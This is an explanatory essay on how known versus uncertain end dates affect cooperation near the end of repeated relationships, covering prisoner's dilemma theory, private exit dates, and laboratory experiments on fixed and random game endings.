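# Known and uncertain end dates: how each affects conduct in the last period

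## What last-period effects are and how end dates differ

People who deal with each other repeatedly have a reason to behave well, because a partner they cheat today can refuse to help them tomorrow. That reason weakens as the relationship nears its end. Economists call the resulting rise in misconduct the last-period effect. Much of the research on it is about whether the effect is weaker when nobody knows the end date than when everyone does.

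Two chief executives could each make this year's results look better and later ones worse, for instance by putting off maintenance. One is 64 and must retire at 65 under company policy. The board can dismiss the other on any day, and nobody knows whether or when it will. The 64-year-old will have left before the later results suffer, so her reason to put off maintenance, which was slight at 55, is now strong. The other executive's reason hardly changes from year to year. It may never be as strong as the 64-year-old's is in her final year, but there is no long early period when it is weak, because any year could be her last.

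In the model of *CEO Horizon, Optimal Pay Duration, and the Escalation of Short‐Termism*, a contract that ties pay to performance equally in every year leads the executive to manipulate results too much, most of all in the final years in office. Henderson and Spindler argue in *Corporate Heroin* that reputation restrains employees because a cheat will struggle to find another job, so the restraint fails once someone has saved enough not to need one. They also argue that firms offer perks and loans partly to keep their executives from saving.

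### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists study this problem with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. To defect is to take a private gain at the partner's expense when cooperation would leave both better off. In the payoffs below, player A's points come first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
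| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A earns more by defecting whatever B does. Defecting gets A 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. B faces the same choice, so two self-interested players who meet only once both defect and get 1 each, though they could have had 3 each by cooperating. If they met repeatedly and took turns exploiting each other, they would average 2.5 per round, which is still less than the 3 from mutual cooperation.

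The idea predates the prisoner's dilemma game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* traces a version to David Hume, who described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each would gain from the other's help, but the farmer who is helped first would have no selfish reason to return the help the next day. His neighbour foresees this and doesn't help him, so both lose their harvests.

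### How a known end unravels cooperation

Suppose the same two players meet exactly four times, and both know this. Backward induction means working out the best move in the final round first, then in the round before it, and so on. By this reasoning, both players defect in every round, even though each could punish a defection by defecting later.

In round 4, the last round, both players defect because no later round remains in which to punish them. In round 3, a player can't deter defection by threatening to defect in round 4, because her partner knows she will do that anyway, so both defect in round 3 as well. The same reasoning applies to round 2 and then to round 1. This spread of defection from the last round to earlier ones is called unraveling.

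Suppose two players both plan to cooperate until a certain round and defect from then on, and one of them considers defecting one round earlier.

| Both cooperate through round | Each earns in total | A player who defects one round sooner earns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 12 | 14 |
| 3 | 10 | 12 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 1 | 6 | 8 |
| none | 4 | – |

At every line, a player gains 2 points by defecting before the partner, but if both defect earlier, each loses 2. Only at the bottom line does neither player gain by defecting earlier, and there each collects 4 points out of a possible 12. Embrey, Frechette and Yuksel (2017) state that cooperation unravels whenever there is a commonly known last round, because only credible threats can deter defection.

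The prediction that players will defect in every round depends on their selfishness being commonly known. In the last round, both defect if both are selfish. In the round before, each must also know that the other is selfish, and in the round before that, each must know that the other knows. Bruttel, Felgendreher and colleagues (2019) point out in *Strategic ignorance in repeated prisoners’ dilemma experiments* that each additional round requires another layer of knowledge.

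A little doubt about the other player is enough to break this chain of reasoning. Suppose A thinks B is either a constant defector or a player of tit for tat, who starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. If A cooperates in round 1, copies B's last move in rounds 2 and 3, and defects in round 4, she earns 14 against tit for tat and 3 against the defector. Constant defection would earn her 8 and 4. Cooperating first is therefore better if she thinks the chance of tit for tat is above one in seven. Game theorists proved a more general result in 1982, showing that with some such doubt there are equilibria in which even rational players defect only near the end.

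Philosophers also question why, after three rounds of mutual cooperation, either player should still be certain that the other will reason her way to defection. *Backward-Induction Arguments* defends the reasoning for ideally rational players against this objection, but stresses that it implies little about ordinary, imperfect ones. That limit seems right, because ordinary players do not behave as the theory predicts. Lindgren and Verendel (2013), in *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners’ Dilemma*, describe the usual human pattern as cooperation through most of the game. Explanations of human play therefore mostly need to account for a fall in cooperation in the last few rounds, and seldom for a collapse from the start.

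### Five kinds of end

A fixed end is a final date that all parties know in advance. Mandatory retirement is a common example. The Irish Times' *WRC upholds mandatory retirement of Eircom technician after 44 years on job* (2026) covered a telephone company worker who said he was fully capable of working past 65. Ireland's Workplace Relations Commission upheld the company's retirement age. After leaving the company, he worked for a contractor. Retired chief executives can also return to work. Hindustan Times' *From Cracker Barrel to Boeing, Companies Are Turning to Retired CEOs* (2026) described boards looking to veterans to steady a company. Someone who hopes to be hired again after retiring still has a reputation to protect in her last month.

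Fixed end dates can also change. Twin Cities Business' *How Old Is Too Old for the C-Suite?* reports that the board of the retailer Target scrapped its rule that chief executives retire at 65 so it could keep Brian Cornell, then 63, for three more years. Boards often override such rules when a company is in crisis or doing very well, according to McGraw Hill's *Employers Can Set a Mandatory Retirement Age* (2024). An executive who knows this can expect to leave on the set date but can't be certain of it.

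With a random end, chance decides after each round whether there will be another, so a further round is always possible and backward induction has no last round to start from. A market trader and a regular customer whose employer might transfer her in any month are roughly in this position. The continuation probability, δ, is the chance that another round follows the present one. The hazard, 1 − δ, is the chance that the relationship ends now, given that it has lasted so far. If δ stays at ¾, the expected number of rounds left, counting the current one, is 1/(1 − δ) = 4 however many have been played, so the players never have reason to act as though the end were nearer.

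A bounded window is an end whose exact date is unknown but which must come by a known latest date. Company boards with a mandatory retirement age are a good approximation. Two thirds of the boards in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, set such an age for directors, most often 75 (Morrison, 2025, *S&P 500 Board Practices Benchmarking*). The age often works as an outer limit rather than a fixed end date, because most directors leave before reaching it. Spencer Stuart's *2026 S&P 500 New Director Snapshot* (2026) found that, among departing directors under such a rule, 32% left at or after the set age and 55% left more than three years before it.

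In strict theory, a latest possible end date is enough to bring unraveling back. If the game cannot go past round 17, both players would defect in round 17, so they would also defect in round 16, and so on back to the first round. The philosopher Gregory Kavka seems to have been the first to notice this, in 1983. Taken literally, the argument leads to an implausible conclusion. A shopkeeper who makes at most one sale a second and lives less than a thousand years cannot serve the same customer more than a trillion times, so by this logic he should cheat the customer on the first visit. A latest date probably matters to real people only when it is near enough for them to think about.

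Many relationships end after notice, which turns an uncertain end date into a known one. For example, a tenant on a rolling lease does not know when it will end until the landlord's letter gives her the date. The notice period is the time between that announcement and the end.

Finally, the end may be known to one side only, as when a team member has secretly accepted a job elsewhere. This need not reduce cooperation much before the last round. If only one player knows that two rounds remain, and her partner will cooperate until she defects, she earns 3 + 5 = 8 by cooperating once and then defecting, but only 5 + 1 = 6 by defecting in both rounds. Salmi (2024), in *Private Information about the Game Horizon*, analyses the harder case in which each partner privately knows her own leaving date and the game stops when the first one leaves. If the dates are unrelated and the chance of continuing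 is high enough, cooperation can last until the final round.

When the dates are closely linked, say because both partners work for a firm that is about to fold, each suspects that the other also knows the end is near, and simple retaliation no longer sustains cooperation. Salmi proves that more elaborate strategies, with some randomising, can still sustain long cooperation provided the link is imperfect and the hazard is small. She suggests that organisations facing upheaval may do better to tell employees privately than publicly.

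### What real cases mix together

Comparing the retiring executive with the one who can lose her job at any time doesn't isolate the effect of knowing the end date, because the two also differ in how much time they have left and in whether their own conduct affects that time.

Time remaining is the easier one to control. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó had some groups of students play games of exactly two or four rounds. In other groups, a participant publicly rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether play continued. The chance of continuing (δ) was ½ or ¾, so the expected lengths were also two and four rounds. Without that matching, extra cooperation under the die might just reflect the prospect of a longer game. But the match is exact only in round 1. By round 4, players with a fixed end have no more rounds to play, while those with δ at ¾ can still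 expect three more, so comparisons late in the game again mix the effect of certainty with that of time remaining.

Uncertain end dates also differ in how the hazard changes from round to round. Under Dal Bó's die, it stayed constant. Bruttel and colleagues used games of 7 to 17 rounds, with most lengths equally likely and the middle ones rarer. Their probabilities imply a hazard of zero for the first six rounds, 11% in round 7, 25% in round 14, 50% in round 16 and 100% in round 17, so players who did not know the length could still tell that the end was getting closer.

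In everyday cases, it is harder to separate uncertainty about the end date from the effect of conduct on it. Like a player waiting for a die roll, a politician facing re-election does not know whether she will still be in office in five years. But voters can reward her for good work, whereas the roll does not depend on how the players behave. When a die decides when a game ends, the only penalty for defection is what the partner does in the remaining rounds, while a politician or employee who misbehaves may also be voted out or dismissed sooner. Future pay can also depend on present conduct. In *Managerial Incentive Problems*, Holmstrom (1999) models managers whose present performance reveals their ability and so sets their future wages, which gives them a reason to work hard even without a bonus.

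So if the executive without a fixed date behaves better than the one about to retire, the reason may be that she fears being fired, not that her end date is uncertain. The same doubt applies to most field evidence, and is the main reason to want laboratory evidence as well.

### Two versions of the claim

The claim that an uncertain end date improves conduct has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that uncertainty removes the sharp drop in cooperation at the end, and the strong version is that it raises cooperation over the whole relationship.

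The weak version is close to common sense, since nobody can save a defection for the last round without knowing which round that is. The strong version does not follow from it. Suppose two players know their game will last ten rounds, and they cooperate for eight and then defect for two. Each earns 26 points. A second pair also plays ten rounds but does not know when the game will end. Each player grows nervous about being the one left with 0, and both defect from round 6 on, earning 20 points each. The second pair shows no drop in cooperation at the end because they had already stopped cooperating.

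The theoretical argument for the strong version is that backward induction rules out all cooperation under a fixed end, while a random end can support it if δ is high enough. But this argument assumes no cooperation under a fixed end, and people cooperate a good deal anyway. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much an uncertain end adds, and their results differ. Dal Bó found more cooperation in games whose end was decided by a die than in fixed games of the same expected length, whereas Bruttel and colleagues found that pairs who didn't know the length avoided the final drop in cooperation but cooperated no more on average.

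## How the chance of continuing supports cooperation

When a game ends at random, a player who defects today risks losing her partner's cooperation in any later rounds. Whether that risk deters her depends on how likely those rounds are.

### Grim trigger and the threshold

Game theorists usually assume that both players follow a strategy called grim trigger, which means cooperating until anyone defects and then defecting for the rest of the game. As before, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0.

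A player who always cooperates earns 3 in every round that takes place. The present round is certain, the next has probability δ, the one after that δ², and so on, so her expected total is 3 × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects now gets 5 in this round and 1 in every later one, since her partner never cooperates again. Her expected total is 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

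3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

A player who defects gains 2 points now but loses 2 in every later round, so defecting doesn't benefit her if she expects, on average, at least one more round after this one. At δ = 0.5 she expects exactly one. Because δ never changes, this comparison is the same in every round.

| δ | Expected rounds | Total from cooperating | Total from defecting at once | Confidence in partner needed |
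| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 4 | 5.3 | never enough |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 12 | 8 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 14 | 6% |

At δ = 0.75, the game lasts four rounds on average, the same length as the fixed game in which cooperation unraveled and each player ended with 4 points. With the uncertain end, cooperating is worth 12 points and defecting at once is worth only 8.

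Few people would want to adopt a strategy as unforgiving as grim trigger at work, but theorists use it because it gives the lowest δ at which both players can be kept cooperating every round. The worst a partner can do after a defection is to defect forever, so if that threat doesn't sustain cooperation, no milder one will. Tit for tat, for example, needs a δ of at least two thirds in this game. Because it forgives, a player can defect against it every other round and collect 5 and 0 in turn. At a lower δ, the early 5s make this worth more than a steady 3.

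Meeting the threshold makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two players who both expect defection will both defect at any δ, and neither can gain by changing her strategy alone. A player therefore also needs some confidence in her partner. The last column of the table shows how much, assuming that the partner either follows grim trigger or always defects. If she opens with cooperation against a constant defector, she loses 1 point, because she gets 0 in the first round instead of 1. At δ = 0.75 she risks that point for a possible gain of 4, so cooperating is worthwhile if she puts the chance of grim trigger at 20% or more. At δ = 0.6 she needs even odds. Some researchers treat δ = 0.6 as a second, higher threshold, reasoning that players who can't be sure of each other may not cooperate below it.

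Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, removed the need for such confidence by having participants play against a computer that they knew followed grim trigger. The payoffs again put the threshold at 0.5, so the best plan was to cooperate in every round when δ was higher and to defect in every round when it was lower. In the main student group, 10% cooperated in the first round at δ = 0.1 and 76% at δ = 0.7. So people respond strongly to the chance of continuing, but across two student groups and one online group, only 1% to 3% of participants made the best choice throughout.

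About half of the participants in the main student group cooperated at least once after their own defection had set off the computer's permanent retaliation, which could only lose them points. A substantial minority cooperated at first and then defected in a round that they apparently guessed would be the last, which Duffy and colleagues call end-timing. Participants had no way of knowing which round that would be, because with a constant δ every round reached is equally likely to be the last, but they may have believed that a game becomes more likely to stop once it has run its expected length. End-timing grew more common with experience.

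### Why uncertainty alone is not enough

The threshold calculation assumes that δ is constant. Suppose instead that the last round is equally likely to be any of rounds 1 to 10, and that both players know this. The end date is still uncertain, but the chance of continuing falls with each round.

| Round reached | 1 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of another round | 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0 |

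In round 9, the chance of another round is 50%, which would be just enough to sustain cooperation if δ were constant. But the game cannot continue past round 10, so cooperation unravels from there back to round 1. The theory therefore predicts no cooperation in this game, even though it lasts 5.5 rounds on average, longer than the game with a constant δ of 0.75.

The later steps of that argument are much weaker than the first ones. If a player believes that her partner will follow grim trigger through round 10, cooperating in round 8 is worth 6.7 points to her and defecting is worth 6. In round 9, each is worth 5.5. She would therefore cooperate through at least round 8, and would stop sooner only if she suspected that her partner planned to quit early. A distant latest date therefore undermines cooperation mainly through what the players expect of each other, and very little through the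 falling number of rounds they can expect to play.

Every real relationship ends eventually, but the people in it seldom have a latest possible end date in mind. Basu (1987) examined how to model such cases in *Modeling finitely-repeated games with uncertain termination*. One possibility is a chance of continuing that keeps falling but never reaches zero. Two ageing business partners, for example, might think another year together less likely each year but never be able to rule it out.

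Suppose the chance of another round is 0.9 after the first round and is multiplied by 0.9 after each later round, so that it is 0.81 after the second. It drops below 0.5 after round 7. From then on, each player expects less than one further round, so the threat of losing later cooperation no longer outweighs the 2 points gained by defecting. If the players have no other way of rewarding each other, they also have no later cooperation to lose by defecting in round 6. Cooperation then unravels back to the first round, as it does when the players know the latest date the game can end.

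While δ is between 0.25 and 0.5, the players still have another way to cooperate, which is to take turns exploiting each other. The player whose turn it is to cooperate gives up 1 point now, getting 0 instead of 1, for a chance of 4 extra points in the next round, when she gets 5 instead of 1. This is worth doing if the next round has at least a one-in-four chance of happening. If δ never fell below 0.25, the prospect of taking turns could even support ordinary mutual cooperation earlier in the game, when δ was high. In this example, though, δ falls below 0.25 in round 14 and keeps falling, so turn-taking fails too, and all cooperation fails with it.

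This game lasts 3.9 rounds on average, about as long as the one with a constant δ of 0.75. But players who reach round 10 can expect three more rounds with the constant δ and only half a round with the falling δ. Expected length is therefore a poor guide to whether an uncertain end will support cooperation, because cooperation depends on how much players will still have to lose once they reach later rounds.

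The lowest δ that can sustain cooperation depends on the payoffs. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) gives an example in which δ falls toward 0.5 without ever reaching it. Each player gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection. If a player gets 5 by defecting against a cooperator, the players never cooperate, however slowly δ falls, but if she gets 4, they can. By the threshold formula, a payoff of 5 from defecting requires a δ of at least (5 − 2)/(5 − 0) = 0.6, and δ eventually drops below that. A payoff of 4 requires a δ of only 0.5, and δ always stays above that.

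### Small favours and a vanishing future

In the most extreme case, δ falls toward zero, which rules out cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Benoît and Krishna explain that because there are only two moves, a player who cooperates always gives up at least some fixed amount, which is 1 point in the game above. Once the chance of another round is small enough, no later reward can make up for that loss.

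People can often cooperate by degrees. Suppose two partners each choose an effort x, which gives both of them x points but takes x²/2 points from the one who makes it. A partner who thinks only of herself picks x = 1, because extra effort beyond that takes more from her than it gives her. If both choose 1.1 instead, each gains 0.1 from the other's extra effort and loses only 0.005 on her own, a net gain of 0.095 per round. Slipping back to 1 would gain her only 0.005, so even a 10% chance of one more round at 1.1 instead of 1, worth 0.0095 to her, is enough to keep her at 1.1.

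As the chance of continuing falls, partners can do smaller favours for each other. Halving the extra effort each puts in roughly halves what each receives from the other, but it cuts the gain from withholding that effort to a quarter of what it was. So there is nearly always some favour small enough to be worth keeping up.

Bernheim and Dasgupta (1995), in *Repeated Games with Asymptotically Finite Horizons*, worked out how fast δ can fall before even this fails. Their result applies to games in which players choose from a continuous range, payoffs vary smoothly with the choices, and the equilibrium of a single round leaves both players worse off than they could be. (It also needs some technical conditions on that equilibrium.) If the successive chances of continuing are δ₁, δ₂, δ₃ and so on, some cooperation is possible when the infinite sum

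½ ln δ₁ + ¼ ln δ₂ + ⅛ ln δ₃ + …

stays finite, and impossible when it runs off to minus infinity. The halving weights come from the relation between favours and temptations. Because the temptation grows with the square of the favour, working back from one round to the one before means taking a square root, which halves the logarithm.

Most gradual declines pass this test. The sequence that destroyed cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, falling by a tenth each time, gives a sum of about −0.21 and passes easily. A chance of continuing that is squared each round (0.9, 0.81, 0.66, 0.43, 0.19, 0.03 and so on) falls too fast to pass.

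Conduct at work is often closer to the effort game than to the prisoner's dilemma, because a colleague can cooperate less without stopping altogether, for example by answering questions less fully or checking a report less carefully. In such relationships, Bernheim and Dasgupta's result makes a gradual decline in cooperation as plausible as a sudden collapse.

### Cooperation up to a known end

An uncertain end is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation unravels when the end is fixed because the last round has only one equilibrium, in which both players defect. Benoît and Krishna show that cooperation can last in a long game with a fixed end if the last round has more than one equilibrium and one of them is bad enough to serve as a punishment.

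Suppose two partners play the prisoner's dilemma three times and then decide separately whether to turn up for a joint presentation to a client. If both come, each gets 4 points. A partner who comes alone loses 1 point, so if each expects the other to stay away, both stay away and get nothing. Suppose also that they plan to present together only if neither has defected. Defecting in the third round then gains a partner 2 points but loses her the 4 from the presentation, so both can cooperate in every round, even though they know which is the last. The threat to stay away is credible because each partner does best by staying away if the other does.

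The same paper covers groups whose members come and go. Each player has a fixed, known lifespan but overlaps with older and younger players, so the group never ends. Benoît and Krishna construct an equilibrium in which, toward the end of each player's life, the others let her have the outcome she likes best for a while, provided she has behaved well until then. As long as that reward lies ahead, she has something to lose by misbehaving. A pension that an employee forfeits for misconduct might work similarly.

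A different explanation for cooperation before a fixed end comes from the game theorist Ariel Rubinstein, who has argued that players generally perceive even a short game of known length as if it had no end. Benoît and Krishna find it curious to suppose this of players who are otherwise rational. They also object that a model without an end gives no particular reason to expect the way players typically behave in the last few rounds of a fixed-length game. That objection seems hard to answer, since a player who didn't notice the end coming would have no reason to defect just before it.

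### When the players know different things

Cooperation unravels from a latest possible date only if both players know the date, each knows the other knows it, and so on. Bruttel and colleagues caution that telling each player an upper limit in private may not create this shared knowledge. Game theorists showed in 1987 that mutual cooperation is possible in equilibrium when players have private information about the number of rounds. This was useful because the older explanation assumed that players knew nothing about when the game would end, which is rarely true.

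*Privately Observed Time Horizons in Repeated Games* (Renault, 1997) models a game in which each player knows an upper limit on its length but thinks her opponent may be overestimating it. If enough rounds remain and the players are patient, they can sustain any outcome that both prefer to the equilibrium of a single round. A player who knows the end is near, but whose opponent may not, has a reason to keep cooperating, because the opponent will cooperate as long as she does.

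Cooperation can be an equilibrium even when the players are only slightly uncertain about the number of rounds. Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation in repeated games*, constructed such cases, in which both players always know the number of rounds to within a small margin and nearly always know it exactly. Each also knows that the other knows, knows that the other knows that she knows, and so on, for a number of layers that is a small fraction of the number of rounds. In an earlier version, *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, the players are never wrong by more than one round.

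In a game of 1,000 rounds, for example, the players might have ten layers of mutual knowledge. If each layer unravels roughly one round, cooperation would unravel in about the last ten rounds, and the first 990 would be unaffected.

Results like Neyman's reduce the difference between fixed and uncertain ends. Few people are as sure of an end date, and of each other's certainty about it, as backward induction requires. A fixed end date may therefore allow almost as much cooperation as a random end, at least until the date is close. The weak version of the claim, about the drop at the end, is thus easier to defend than the strong one.

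### Partners who know when they will leave

Salmi's model shows how private knowledge of a leaving date affects cooperation. Two partners each decide in every period whether to work or shirk. Working lowers the worker's own payoff by P and raises her partner's by R, which is larger than P. If both work, each gets R − P, and if both shirk, each gets 0. The partnership needs both of them, and each has a chance δ of staying on from one period to the next, so it continues with probability δ².

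Each partner shirks in her own last period, which only she knows. In the period before, she can shirk and save P, but then her partner will shirk in the next period. If she works, a partner whose own exit lies further off will work in the next period too, and so bring her R. The chance that the partner's exit does lie further off is δ². Working is therefore worthwhile if δ² × R is at least P, or

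δ² ≥ P/R.

If working takes 2 points from one partner and gives the other 4, cooperation requires each partner to have at least a 71% chance of staying on from one period to the next.

Salmi points out that the condition for cooperation is the same when the partners know nothing about their own exit dates. A partner who privately knows when they will leave stops working in their last period, but nothing else changes. A resignation letter, by contrast, reveals one partner's date to the other. If both partners announced their dates to each other, cooperation would unravel completely.

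Simple retaliation, in which each partner works until someone shirks, fails if the partners' exit dates are too closely linked. In Salmi's model, α is the chance that the partners share an exit date, and their dates are otherwise unrelated. The strategy fails once α reaches (R − P)/(R + P), where R is the benefit and P is the cost, however small the hazard is. With a benefit of 4 and a cost of 2, that limit is one third.

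Above the limit, each partner has to randomise between working and shirking, starting some number of periods before her exit date. A partner who works in such a period is less likely to be about to leave, so each period of work lowers the suspicion that the two share an exit date. In equilibrium, this suspicion falls just enough to make another period of work worthwhile. The number of periods with randomising doesn't grow with the length of the partnership, so if α is below 1, the partners in a long partnership cooperate nearly all the time.

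Similar reasoning applies to a firm about to go bankrupt, where each worker has probably heard the news but can't be certain that her colleagues have. It also applies to a partnership in which A is leaving and B may or may not know. In this case, B is the one with a reputation to build. If she knows but keeps working, she makes it more plausible that she hasn't heard, which gives A a reason to keep working too.

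It is doubtful how much of this applies to real colleagues, because the partners must randomise with exactly the probabilities that leave each other indifferent, which nobody does on purpose. Salmi notes that the resulting decline in cooperation over the last few periods resembles what experimenters see in games of known length. But the behaviour of players who think their partner might be playing tit for tat also resembles those results, so the resemblance alone can't show which explanation is right.

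### A test with two different numbers

In *Time to Defect*, Bruttel, Güth and Kamecke (2007) tested unequal knowledge of a game's length in the laboratory. Two players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma each privately received a number. One received the true length, R rounds, and the other received R − 5. Neither player knew which number she had.

One player has the number 20 and knows that her partner has either 15 or 25, which she thinks equally likely. The game lasts 20 rounds if he has 15 and 25 rounds if he has 25. She knows that the game is finite and that her partner knows this too, but there is no latest round that they can both take for granted. If he has 25, he thinks that she might have 30 and that the game might therefore last 30 rounds. If she did have 30, she would think it might last 35. Backward induction has no agreed place to start, so mutual cooperation until just before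 the end is an equilibrium, as is mutual defection from the outset.

If the game reaches round 21, the player with the number 20 knows that it will last exactly 25 rounds. Her partner, whose number is 25, still thinks it might last until round 30, so under the cooperative equilibrium he will cooperate through round 25 if she has given him no reason to stop. Her best plan is therefore to cooperate through round 24 and defect in round 25.

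Many participants cooperated beyond the round given by their own number. This fits the cooperative equilibrium, but it is weak evidence that unequal knowledge caused the cooperation, because people also cooperate through most of a game whose length everyone knows.

### What the calculations assume

In all of these models, a point in the next round, if there is one, is worth the same or nearly the same as a point now. For an impatient player, the threshold applies to the chance of continuing multiplied by the weight she gives to the future. If she values the next round's points at only 60% of today's, a δ of 0.75 is reduced to 0.45, and she defects. An employee who has saved enough not to need another job is in a similar position. Dislike of risk also raises the threshold, though Duffy and colleagues calculate that in their game a player would have to dislike risk to an implausible degree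 for defection to be the better choice at a δ of 0.67.

The partner must also be able to see what happened. In the prisoner's dilemma she finds out immediately, because she gets 0. If a defector can instead collect 5 points for several rounds before the partner notices, cooperation requires at least a one-half chance that the game will last that many more rounds. At δ = 0.75 that chance is 56% for two rounds and 42% for three, so a partner who takes three rounds to notice can't deter defection. If both players can change their moves at any instant, the delay nearly disappears, along with most of the gain from defecting first. The effects of neglected maintenance may take years to show. An executive with a good chance of keeping her job in any one year may still have a poor chance of being there when they appear. In that case, an uncertain end date gives her little reason to spend money on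 maintenance.

Finally, the gain from defecting must be small enough for later losses to outweigh it. If a single defection is worth 12 points instead of 5, the minimum chance of continuing that supports cooperation rises from 0.5 to 0.82. If it is worth 1,003 points, the minimum rises to 0.998, or an expected game of about 500 rounds. A purchasing manager who trades fairly with a supplier every month, in the hope of many more months, may still take one very large bribe. Hiding the end date from her would hardly deter her, since even a long career of honest dealing is worth less to her than the bribe.

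## Laboratory comparisons of fixed and random endings

In the laboratory, researchers can change how a game ends without introducing the fear of dismissal that complicates most field evidence. Those who have compared fixed and random endings mostly agree about what happens in the last few rounds, but not about average cooperation.

### Games of the same expected length

Dal Bó recruited 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, to compare games fixed at two or four rounds with games that continued after each round with probability δ (½ or ¾), determined by a die roll. Students in both groups also played single-round games. Each student played up to ten matches under each rule, where a match was one complete repeated game with the same partner. No two students met twice, and the pairing ensured that nothing a student did in one match could affect the partners she met later.

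The table shows the share of players who cooperated in each round. It covers the fourth match onward, because students did most of their learning in the first three.

| Ending | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Die, δ = ¾ | 46.2% | 40.8% | 38.8% | 34.6% |
| Fixed, 4 rounds | 34.6% | 21.6% | 19.0% | 10.6% |
| Die, δ = ½ | 30.9% | 26.1% | 19.9% | 12.5% |
| Fixed, 2 rounds | 13.3% | 6.9% | – | – |
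| Fixed, 1 round | 10.3% | – | – | – |

The die game at δ = ¾ and the four-round game have the same expected number of rounds left only in round 1, so the 11.6-point gap in cooperation in that round is the best measure of the effect of the ending itself. By round 4 the gap had grown to 24 points, and players in the fixed game cooperated about as rarely as people who met for a single round.

Length alone also made a large difference. In the fixed games, first-round cooperation was 13.3% with two rounds and 34.6% with four. If Dal Bó had compared the random-ending game at δ = ¾ with the two-round game, he would have found a gap of 33 points, about two thirds of it due to the difference in length.

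Even with the lengths matched, the comparison would mislead if students overestimated how long games ended by a die roll last. Dal Bó checked this in an additional experiment by asking participants to estimate the length of a game with a random end. About 93% gave the correct number or a lower one.

A random ending barely raised cooperation when the probability of another round, δ, was too low to support it. Dal Bó used two sets of payoffs. By the formula for grim trigger, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium with the first set if δ is at least 0.54, and with the second if δ is at least 0.45, so δ = ½ is high enough only for the second. At that δ, both players cooperated in 18.8% of rounds with the second set and 3.2% with the first, hardly more than the 3.0% in one-round games with the first set's payoffs.

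Cooperation also varied from round to round in the games that ended by die roll. At δ = ¾ it fell to 25% in round 7 and recovered to 31% by round 12. Dal Bó thinks the fall came partly from players punishing earlier defections, and the recovery from some of those punishments ending. Fewer than one game in five reaches round 7 at this δ, so the later figures come from few pairs.

### A random end after 22 certain rounds

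In *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments*, Normann and Wallace (2004) had every pair play at least 22 rounds and varied only the rule for ending the game. Eighty students at Royal Holloway, University of London, played one match each, with ten pairs under each of four rules. The first group knew that the game would last exactly 22 rounds, and the second knew only that it would last at least that long. The third group knew that the game would continue after round 22 with a probability of one in six, and the fourth knew that it would continue with a probability of five in six.

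Over the first 22 rounds, players who knew the end cooperated 41.8% of the time. Those who knew only the minimum length cooperated 51.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for those with the one-in-six chance and 61.3% for those with the five-in-six chance. None of these differences was statistically significant. In the last three rounds, cooperation dropped significantly among players who knew the end, and the other groups showed no comparable drop.

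A gap of almost 20 points is weak evidence that the ending rule makes no difference to average cooperation. Partners tend to settle into cooperating together or defecting together, so a pair that plays 22 rounds provides little more information than a single observation. Among the ten pairs who knew the end, three cooperated in at least 42 of their 44 choices and three in at most 3. With that much variation, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between the known end and the five-in-six rule runs from about −16 to +55 points. These data are consistent with no effect and with one as large as Dal Bó's. Normann and Wallace would have needed about 55 pairs under each rule to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true gap of 20 points.

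A difference in average cooperation is also harder to detect in longer games. If a known end lowers cooperation by 30 points in each of the last three rounds and has no effect before then, average cooperation falls by 22.5 points in a four-round game but by only about 4 points in a 22-round game. Dal Bó's fixed games were so short that nearly every round was close to the end.

The two groups with a random end cooperated equally often, although theory predicts a large difference between them. With Normann and Wallace's payoffs, cooperation in theory requires a continuation probability (δ) of at least 0.31. One group had only a one-in-six chance of another round, so its cooperation should have unraveled from round 22 back to the start. It didn't, and these players showed no clear drop in cooperation at the end, even though there was a five-in-six chance that round 22 would be their last. Perhaps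 even a small chance of another round makes people hesitate to defect, but ten pairs are too few to establish that.

Normann and Wallace (2011), in *The impact of the termination rule on cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma*, again reported no significant difference in average cooperation between the ending rules, but they found that longer games produced more cooperation. They suggest that people may need practice, such as playing the whole game several times, before backward induction influences them much.

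### Shared funds and trust

The final drop also occurs when people can choose how much to cooperate, instead of having only the two moves of the prisoner's dilemma. Anderson, Hicks and Turscak (2025), in *Cooperation in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules*, put 180 students at William & Mary, a university in Virginia, into groups of four. Each student received five tokens in every round. A token she kept was worth $1. A token she put into a shared fund paid 50 cents to each of the four members, so she lost 50 cents by contributing it, while the other three gained $1.50 in total.

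Each group stayed together for one game. It lasted exactly 6 rounds, exactly 11 rounds, or until a six-sided die came up six, which gives an expected length of 6 rounds. Fifteen groups played under each rule. The table shows the average number of tokens, out of five, that a student contributed.

| Ending | First three rounds | Last three rounds | All rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Die, δ = 5/6 | 2.78 | 2.75 | 2.72 |
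| Fixed, 6 rounds | 2.64 | 1.89 | 2.26 |
| Fixed, 11 rounds | 2.49 | 0.98 | 1.88 |

The most informative comparison is in round 6, when both sets of groups with a fixed end had played the same number of rounds. Students in their last round contributed 1.08 tokens, and students with five more rounds to come contributed 2.07. Both knew their end date, so the difference can only come from how near it was.

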